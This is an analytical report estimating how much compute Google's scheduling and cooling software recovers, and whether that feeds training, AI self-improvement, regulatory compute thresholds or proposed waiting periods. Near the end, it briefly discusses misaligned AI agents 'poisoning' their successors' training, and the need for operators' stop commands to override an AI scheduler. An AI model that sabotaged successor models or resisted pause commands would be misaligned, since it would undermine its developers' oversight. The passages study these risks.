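AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule and NILAS recover capacity on general-purpose servers. Training uses such servers mainly to filter and convert the data that a model learns from and to run the simulated environments in which it practices during reinforcement learning. If the task is to repair a program, for instance, accelerators run the model while ordinary processors run the program and its tests. A large training run needs many of these environments at once.

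Extra CPU servers speed up training only if accelerators spend time waiting for CPUs. Suppose accelerators spend 10% of a run waiting. If the run gets 0.7% more CPUs and the waiting time shrinks in proportion, the run finishes 0.07% sooner.

The gain could be larger if training received all the recovered servers. Suppose the supporting work uses 2% of a company's ordinary servers, and the company gives it all the recovered servers, which make up 0.7% of the fleet. The work then has 35% more servers, the waits shrink by about a quarter, and the run finishes 2.6% sooner.

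A company that could speed up its largest training run by adding ordinary servers wouldn't need a better scheduling rule to do it. Ordinary servers cost far less than accelerators, so the company would already have taken some from less valuable work. The bottlenecks that last are more likely to be slow software, storage or networks, which extra servers don't fix. This argument is weaker when servers are scarce, because other users then compete for each one, and cloud customers had trouble getting ordinary virtual machines in 2026.

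The published accounts don't mention recovered capacity being used for training. A server that NILAS empties and Google moves to another pool could be used to prepare training data, but Ling and colleagues don't say that this has happened. Novikov and colleagues say only that the AlphaEvolve rule allows more tasks to be completed on the same machines.

### Who decides

Google starts with a forecast when deciding how to allocate computing capacity. Ashkenazi said the company adds up demand from its own teams and cloud customers, works out the computing required and its cost, and estimates the return on each use. It then tracks the results often and moves capacity when demand differs from the forecast. Moving capacity is fairly easy because Google's internal work runs mostly on TPUs.

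If planners forecast that a scheduling rule will recover 0.7% of their server capacity, they can order fewer servers, which saves money but doesn't add compute. When servers are in short supply, planners would probably still buy as many as they can get, so the recovered capacity would add to the total compute available.

In July, Pichai said Google first allocates capacity to what it needs to develop AI at the frontier, then to products such as Search and YouTube and to Cloud. Within Cloud, serving Google's own models comes first. This order may direct recovered capacity away from training. If frontier development already gets what it needs, an unexpected extra 1% goes to the uses further down the list. Training would gain only if its needs grow with the fleet, which is quite possible, since a lab can nearly always use more chips.

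Some of Google's researchers describe much stronger competition for computing power. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites current and former employees who say that computing power goes mostly to high-priority projects such as improving Gemini, and that researchers sometimes lose out to paying customers. Andrew Dai left Google's AI lab to found a startup because he didn't expect to get enough computing power for a project on visual reasoning. He said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work. Google told Bloomberg that it has a rigorous process for giving compute to its most important priorities.

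Both accounts can be true, since Pichai was talking about the flagship model and Dai about work outside it. Dai's example also suggests that extra capacity would benefit smaller projects. The large run took priority over them in 2024, so recovering more chips that year would probably have spared some of them without making the run any bigger.

Google once relied more on a kind of market to allocate chips. According to Dai and another former researcher, Anna Goldie, researchers at Google Brain (a lab that later merged with DeepMind) received credits to spend on chips at a price that rose and fell with demand. Some used their teammates' credits while the teammates slept or were on vacation. In such a market, recovered capacity lowers the price and everyone gets slightly more, whereas managers now decide where it goes.

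SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, thinks the head of Google Cloud has probably gained more control over how Google allocates compute. This is an outside opinion, and it fits poorly with Pichai's order of priority.

### How the compute is divided

Training competes with much other work for Google's compute. Ashkenazi said that about half of Google's machine-learning compute in 2026, or slightly more, would go to Cloud. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that this half includes business customers' use of Gemini. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models, including all their inference, account for slightly under half of Google's total, and that much of the rest goes to outside customers and internal systems such as content recommendation.

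In September Epoch AI estimated DeepMind's end-of-2025 compute as equivalent to 1.58 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The range is wide because Google doesn't publish how it allocates compute internally.

A lab divides its own share of compute between research and development, which includes training, and inference for its users. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Final training runs, which produce the released models, take only a small part of the research and development share. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The estimates are rough. Excluding video models, for example, lowers MiniMax's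 share to about 12%.

These figures are also shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so they account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. Denain and Wu attribute the difference to waits between experiments, failed jobs and debugging, which are partly operational losses. Much of the chip time that better software could recover in a lab may therefore come from experiments, and researchers would most likely use it to run more of them.

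How much extra compute final training runs get depends almost entirely on how the lab allocates the recovered capacity. Suppose a lab has a million chips and uses 500,000 for inference, 450,000 for experiments and other research, and 50,000 for final runs. These are roughly OpenAI's proportions if its 2024 pattern held in 2025. If better operations recover 1% of capacity, the lab gains the equivalent of 10,000 chips. Dividing the gain in the same proportions gives final runs 500 more chips, a 1% increase. Giving it all to final runs increases their compute by 20%, and giving it all to inference leaves their compute unchanged.

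The lab could get the 20% without better operations by moving 10,000 chips from inference to training. It hasn't done so because it values the other uses more. Training runs also don't necessarily grow when fleets do. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI notes that companies kept building infrastructure while the growth of training runs slowed.

Developers rely on experiments to decide which ideas are worth using in the next frontier model's final training run. Recovered time spent on experiments therefore helps frontier development, but it won't appear in any estimate of a model's training compute.

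### Compared with the growth of the fleet

A one-time gain of 0.7% moves a growing fleet slightly ahead of schedule. If the fleet doubles every year, the time it takes to grow by 0.7% is:

365 × ln(1.007) ÷ ln(2) = 3.7 days

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The gain keeps the fleet 3.7 days ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but does not make it grow faster. The table gives this lead for other gains and growth rates. The 3.3% and 5.0% gains are the two results of the earlier worked example, and 31% is the most that site could gain with perfect cooling, scheduling and recovery.

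| One-time gain | Fleet doubles yearly | Fleet triples yearly | Fleet doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 3.7 days | 2.3 days | 1.8 days |
| 3.3% | 17 days | 11 days | 9 days |
| 5.0% | 26 days | 16 days | 13 days |
| 31% | 142 days | 90 days | 71 days |

The faster rates are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's quadrupled, equivalent to doubling every six months. RTTNews' *Google Pushes To Double AI Computing Power Every Six Months* reports that Google's leaders told employees in late 2025 that its computing capacity had to double every six months to meet demand. That was a target, and Google's electricity use rose by only 38.4% in 2025, though newer chips do more work per watt.

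However, these growth rates are for AI computing, and the 0.7% comes from a rule for ordinary servers, whose number probably grows much more slowly. If that number grows by 10% a year, 0.7% equals about 27 days of growth.

To raise the growth rate itself, operators would need a new gain every year. A fleet that doubles annually and also becomes 5% more productive each year grows by a factor of 2.1 a year, so it doubles in 11.2 months instead of 12. At the site in the worked example, with its ceiling of 31%, 5% annual gains would run out in the sixth year.

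Epoch AI estimates that Google had the equivalent of about four million H100s in operation at the end of 2025. If better operations recovered 0.7% of that fleet's accelerator time, the gain would equal about 28,000 H100s, more than the 16,000 GPUs Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. At the GPU prices Denain and Wu assume, renting that many for a year would cost roughly $370 million to $740 million.

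A company would put engineers on the problem because of the absolute amount of computing capacity recovered, especially when it can't buy more chips. For forecasting AI progress, the number of days of computing growth that the gain equals matters more. A company that is 3.7 days ahead on computing will not release its next model noticeably sooner.

### Compared with capital spending

Alphabet plans to spend $195–205 billion on property and equipment in 2026. At the top of that range, 0.7% is about $1.4 billion, or two and a half days of spending. It is tempting to treat this as the value of AlphaEvolve's rule, but spending is only a rough stand-in for capacity, for several reasons:

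- About 40% of the money goes to data centers and networking equipment and about 60% to servers, according to S&P Global (2026). Taking 0.7% of the server portion alone gives $0.9 billion. Much of that portion pays for accelerators, and Alphabet doesn't publish the amount for ordinary servers.
- The rule recovers a share of all the machines Google already has, while capital spending pays for additions. A fleet built up over many years may have cost more than one year's budget or less, depending on how fast the budget has grown.
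- A dollar buys more computing each year. Epoch AI puts the improvement in AI chips at about 30% a year. In 2025 the largest cloud companies raised their spending by about 70%, which would buy 2.2 times as much computing (1.7 × 1.3). The AI compute installed that year was in fact 2.7 times the previous year's.
- Some spending comes before the capacity it pays for, as when a company puts up a building this year and fills it next year.
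- Rented capacity adds computing without adding to capital spending. Ashkenazi expected the cost of renting from other companies to reduce Cloud's operating margin.

The $1.4 billion therefore gives only a sense of scale. Google might have bought fewer servers because of the rule, but it has published no figure for purchases avoided.

Growth in spending also quickly overtakes a saving. Alphabet's capital spending rose by $6.4 billion from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, more than four times the $1.4 billion. The company had to spend at least another $63 billion in the last quarter to reach its range for the year.

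### Whether cheaper computation raises demand

An efficiency gain makes each computation cheaper, so people may use more computing, which economists call the *rebound effect*. Its size depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the cost of computing falls by 1%. If use rises by 0.5%, the company needs about 0.5% fewer chips. If use rises by 1.5%, it needs 0.5% more. The second case, in which greater efficiency increases total consumption, is called the Jevons paradox, after an economist who described it for coal in the nineteenth century.

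Google's figures are consistent with a strong rebound but don't prove one. Pichai said in July that the cost of a response in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, had fallen to its lowest since launch, and that AI Mode was increasing the total number of searches. The company's models were processing about 22 billion tokens (pieces of text) a minute for developers and business customers, up 38% from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Google also released new models and features over the same period, so it's unclear how much of the growth came from lower costs.

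During a shortage, users take up recovered capacity even without a fall in price. Ashkenazi told analysts in July that Google was still short of supply after several quarters of shortage, and that demand was strong from both cloud customers and its own businesses (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Cloud customers had signed contracts for $514 billion of future services. According to Epoch AI, GPU rental prices across the industry had risen by about 30% by May, even as chips became more cost-effective. A 0.7% gain in capacity is too small to reverse that rise, and waiting customers would use it almost at once.

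The rebound would cancel the saving for a company that wanted to use less electricity, but a company that wanted more computing would get the full 0.7%. It is unclear what share of that goes to training.

Selling capacity to customers can also help training later, because Google spends part of the revenue on more chips, some of which go to DeepMind. Ashkenazi said in February that most of the year's capital spending would go to compute for DeepMind and to meeting demand from cloud customers, SiliconANGLE reported. The benefit to training takes a year or more to arrive, and so many other things affect Alphabet's budget that nobody could trace the effect of a 0.7% gain.

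Some of the capacity Google sells may reach frontier training sooner, at another company. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* notes that Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, whose models compete directly with Gemini. If Google recovers accelerator time and Anthropic rents it, the first frontier model to benefit could be a version of Claude.

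## Whether a narrow operations system takes part in AI self-improvement

Cooling software can free up power for a frontier training run even if it holds no information about AI. Lazic and colleagues' server-floor controller used data such as temperatures and fan speeds, none of which describes machine learning or people. At a site with spare chips but limited power, the power it saves could still help an AI company train a larger model.

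### Restricted knowledge and the supply of compute

Software with such narrow knowledge can still speed up AI development, because the controller only has to save energy. People who know what the chips are for decide to run more accelerators on the freed power and to use them for training. Keeping information about machine learning out of the controller's data would therefore not remove its effect on AI development.

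Job placement works the same way. A system could solve the bin-packing problem that Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve without being told that the numbers represent processors and memory, and the solution would work just as well in a data center.

This argument is sound, but it also shows that the contribution has little to do with the software itself. DeepMind's cooling method did nothing for AI when Luo and colleagues ran it outside data centers, and at a chip-limited site it would save only money. Adding to the supply of compute is also not enough to count as AI improving AI, since a thermostat can do the same.

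The contribution is also limited, because even a controller that understood machine learning thoroughly couldn't save more than the site's PUE overhead.

Restricting a system's knowledge and access still limits the harm it could do if it were faulty. A controller that can't read or change the job queue can't prioritize one training run over another, and one that can't edit code can't alter a model. However, these restrictions don't affect how people use the computing capacity the system frees.

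### The rule and the system that wrote it

The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found is a few lines of arithmetic that turn four numbers into a score. It can't start a job, move one or change its own code. Novikov and colleagues describe a version of AlphaEvolve that uses two of Google's language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to propose many edits quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro to propose fewer but better ones. Unlike the rule, these models have broad knowledge, including of machine learning, and AlphaEvolve has also used them on training kernels and TPU circuits.

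The narrowness of a finished rule therefore doesn't show how much knowledge went into finding it. A company could try to restrict the search system too, by telling it less about each problem, but that might make it less effective. AlphaEvolve did worse on mathematical problems when its prompts left out background information.

The table compares the rule and AlphaEvolve with two systems that act on working equipment. The last row combines features of the agents that Microsoft, OpenAI and others have described.

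| System | Information it uses | What it can do | Checks on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | A job's needs and a machine's free capacity | Return a score | Borg excludes unsuitable machines first |
| DeepMind's cooling controller | Readings from thousands of plant sensors | Change equipment settings every five minutes | Local limits and human override |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini's general knowledge, the starting program, earlier attempts and their scores | Write programs and test them | An evaluator, then the engineers who decide what to install |
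| Language-model agent on a training cluster | Logs, measurements and code, plus the model's general knowledge | Diagnose faults, write detection rules and, in some designs, repair software | Tests on past data, code review or engineers on call |

The cooling controller acts all day without waiting for approval, but only on pumps, fans and similar equipment. A cluster agent has much broader knowledge and may help debug its successor's training run, as OpenAI's Codex did. If such an agent can edit training code or choose which checkpoint a run resumes from, its mistakes could change the new model.

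*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, could "poison" the development of their successors. That risk depends on the agent's access and has little to do with how much chip time it saves.

### Whether the loop closes

For AI to improve itself, a better model must improve the system that helped produce it. DeepMind's cooling controller doesn't meet this condition. Its neural networks learn from plant data, so a better Gemini model doesn't change them unless engineers use Gemini to design a new controller.

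AlphaEvolve does meet this condition, because its results improve when it runs on a better language model. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues wrote that the gains from all of AlphaEvolve's improvements to its own infrastructure and base models, including the faster training kernel, were "moderate" and took on the order of months to feed back into its next version. The scheduling rule probably contributed less to this feedback, since it recovers capacity on general-purpose servers.

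Novikov and colleagues said in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, but they gave no new estimate of the loop's strength or speed. AlphaEvolve can find a better kernel in days instead of months, but this doesn't shorten the loop much because the next base model still has to be trained, and Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more.

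A simple calculation shows what a weak loop adds. Suppose that every 1% of extra compute leads, through a better model, to another *k*% of recovered compute. The gains then add up to:

total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − *k*)

If *k* were 0.1, a first gain of 0.7% would grow to 0.78% and stop there. The loop would sustain itself only if *k* were at least 1. Nobody has published a value of *k* for data-center operations, but *k* must fall toward zero as the recoverable waste runs out.

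Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement much more strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. None of the systems in the table does that.

### Operational gains in models of accelerating progress

Some researchers have modeled whether AI could speed up its own development without any more chips or human researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds two conditions for an acceleration that sustains itself. AI must take over research tasks fast enough, and the research that each unit of compute can do on those tasks must also grow fast enough. The second condition is:

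efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research input > 1

Tadepalli's central estimate is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, which only just meets the condition. The growth rates are in natural logarithms, so 0.92 means efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli cautions against reading this as the probability of such an acceleration.

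Operational gains fit the definition of efficiency, since a better scheduler gets more research out of the same chips. But the data hardly reflect them. Tadepalli relies mainly on three estimates of progress in training methods and on how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score on a science test has fallen, a rate inferred from the prices of open models. Better scheduling may have helped some providers cut their prices, but the data can't show how much.

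A one-time operational gain of 0.7% would have little effect on whether the condition is met, even though the estimate is close to 1. It would raise the ratio from 1.07 to 1.08 for a single year, a tiny change compared with the width of the interval. After that year, the gain would no longer count, because the condition is about growth that continues.

The model also assumes that efficiency can keep rising forever, but operational efficiency has a limit. The 31% maximum in the worked example is about 0.4 of a doubling, but the condition requires more than one doubling of efficiency for every doubling of research input. If operations were the only source of efficiency gains, the supply of automated research would level off while new ideas kept getting harder to find. Progress in the model would then slow, however many research tasks AI could perform.

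Chan and colleagues treat more efficient training and inference on existing hardware as a software advance, which seems to include better scheduling. Cooling that makes room for more chips is closer to what they call a hardware advance. They expect software advances to feed back faster, and the same difference exists within operations, where an operator can use a new scheduling rule at once but may wait months for the chips that would use the power freed by better cooling. The estimates of research returns they cite come from past progress in three areas of AI research, so they include no separate figure for operations.

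Operational gains would matter most if a compute shortage were holding back research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily research labor can replace compute. They find that labor replaces compute readily in their baseline model but not in a version that focuses on frontier experiments. If the second version is right, a large workforce of AI researchers would spend much of its time waiting for chips, and 5% more chip time could allow up to 5% more research. Tadepalli's model leaves out compute used for experiments, so it can't show this effect.

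Forecasts based on total training compute may include operational gains without separating them out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of physical training compute at 4.5-fold a year. If that figure measures the arithmetic that training runs perform, it includes gains from faster recovery from failures as well as from new chips.

The best outside evidence on how much AI is speeding up a frontier lab makes a large effect from operations unlikely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week study of research at Anthropic, conducted in 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the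 analysis.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Better operations therefore can't have caused much of it by making training runs larger, though they could have helped by freeing compute for more experiments. Outsiders can't check this because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

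Common measures of automation can also miss operations software. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research and development into 378 kinds of task and weights each by the staff time it takes. An installed scheduling rule takes almost no staff time, so it would barely count in such a measure even if it recovered thousands of servers.

### Thresholds on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. As enacted, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. Running a data center more efficiently lets a developer do more training in the same time, but it doesn't change how many computing operations a given training run requires.

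Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 35,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and program goodput is 40%. The number of operations that contribute to the finished model is:

chips × peak speed × program goodput × runtime goodput × seconds

At a runtime goodput of 90%, this comes to 0.98 × 10²⁶ operations. If better recovery raises runtime goodput to 94.5%, the total rises to 1.03 × 10²⁶ and crosses California's threshold. A rule based on operations can therefore treat the two runs differently, while one based on the number of chips would treat them alike. Better training methods are harder for laws that count operations to account for, because they can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

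Reducing waste could move a training run below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a model needs 0.97 × 10²⁶ operations, but failures force the developer to repeat 5% of the work. If the count includes repeated work, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁶. If the developer could recover from failures without repeating any work, training the same model would stay below the threshold.

A threshold for each model also doesn't limit how many models a company trains. A developer that recovers 5% of its fleet's capacity could use that capacity for extra experiments or for more models below the threshold, without raising the amount counted toward any one model's threshold.

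### Waiting periods for new models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed rules based on what AI systems do. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the details. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day version, during which it won't use such a model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

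Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At the "mundane" end are tasks that AI companies have given to models for years, such as making chips' mathematical operations more efficient and writing code to filter data. Scheduling and cooling would presumably belong there too. But the waiting period depends on which model does the work and for what purpose, so its effect differs between operations systems:

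- **Cooling controllers and installed scheduling rules** would probably be unaffected, since they aren't frontier models. A rule that an older model wrote could stay in use.
- **A search for new scheduling rules** could be affected if it ran on the new model. Anthropic's pledge depends on the aim of the research, and the aim here is to save capacity. The proposed law might depend on the effect, and extra capacity could help produce a more capable model. But on that reading, the law might also stop the new model from helping to negotiate a purchase of chips.
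- **An agent that debugs its successor's training run** is the likeliest to be covered. Even so, a company could argue that keeping a run going is maintenance and not research.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't apply to safety and security work. Parekh also reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of them found by its models. So a new model could repair a security flaw in the cluster scheduler on its first day. It is less clear whether it could also make the scheduler pack jobs more tightly, and one code change might both repair the flaw and improve the packing.

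An inspector enforcing the wait would need logs of the search, because a seven-line rule doesn't show which model wrote it. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs, and they could check those logs.

Applying the wait to operations work would be a small burden on developers. Delaying a 0.7% gain by 90 days loses about 0.6 days of the fleet's output, and older models could keep working on operations in the meantime. For the same reasons, the wait would hardly slow AI development. The better reason to apply it to cluster agents is that they have access to the next model while it trains.

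Häggström considers the 14-day wait far too short. He calculates that it would delay progress by 84 days over six generations of models, and only if no progress happened and no technological overhang built up during each wait. Operations work could add to that overhang, because a company could keep installing chips and improving its scheduler during the wait, then give the new model a larger and better-run fleet at the end.

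Chan and colleagues also suggest that data-center operators and AI companies develop ways to pause particular AI research workloads. The cluster scheduler would probably have to carry out such a pause, since it decides which jobs run. If an AI agent managed the scheduler, the operator's commands to stop jobs would need to override the agent's, much as human commands take precedence in DeepMind's cooling system.
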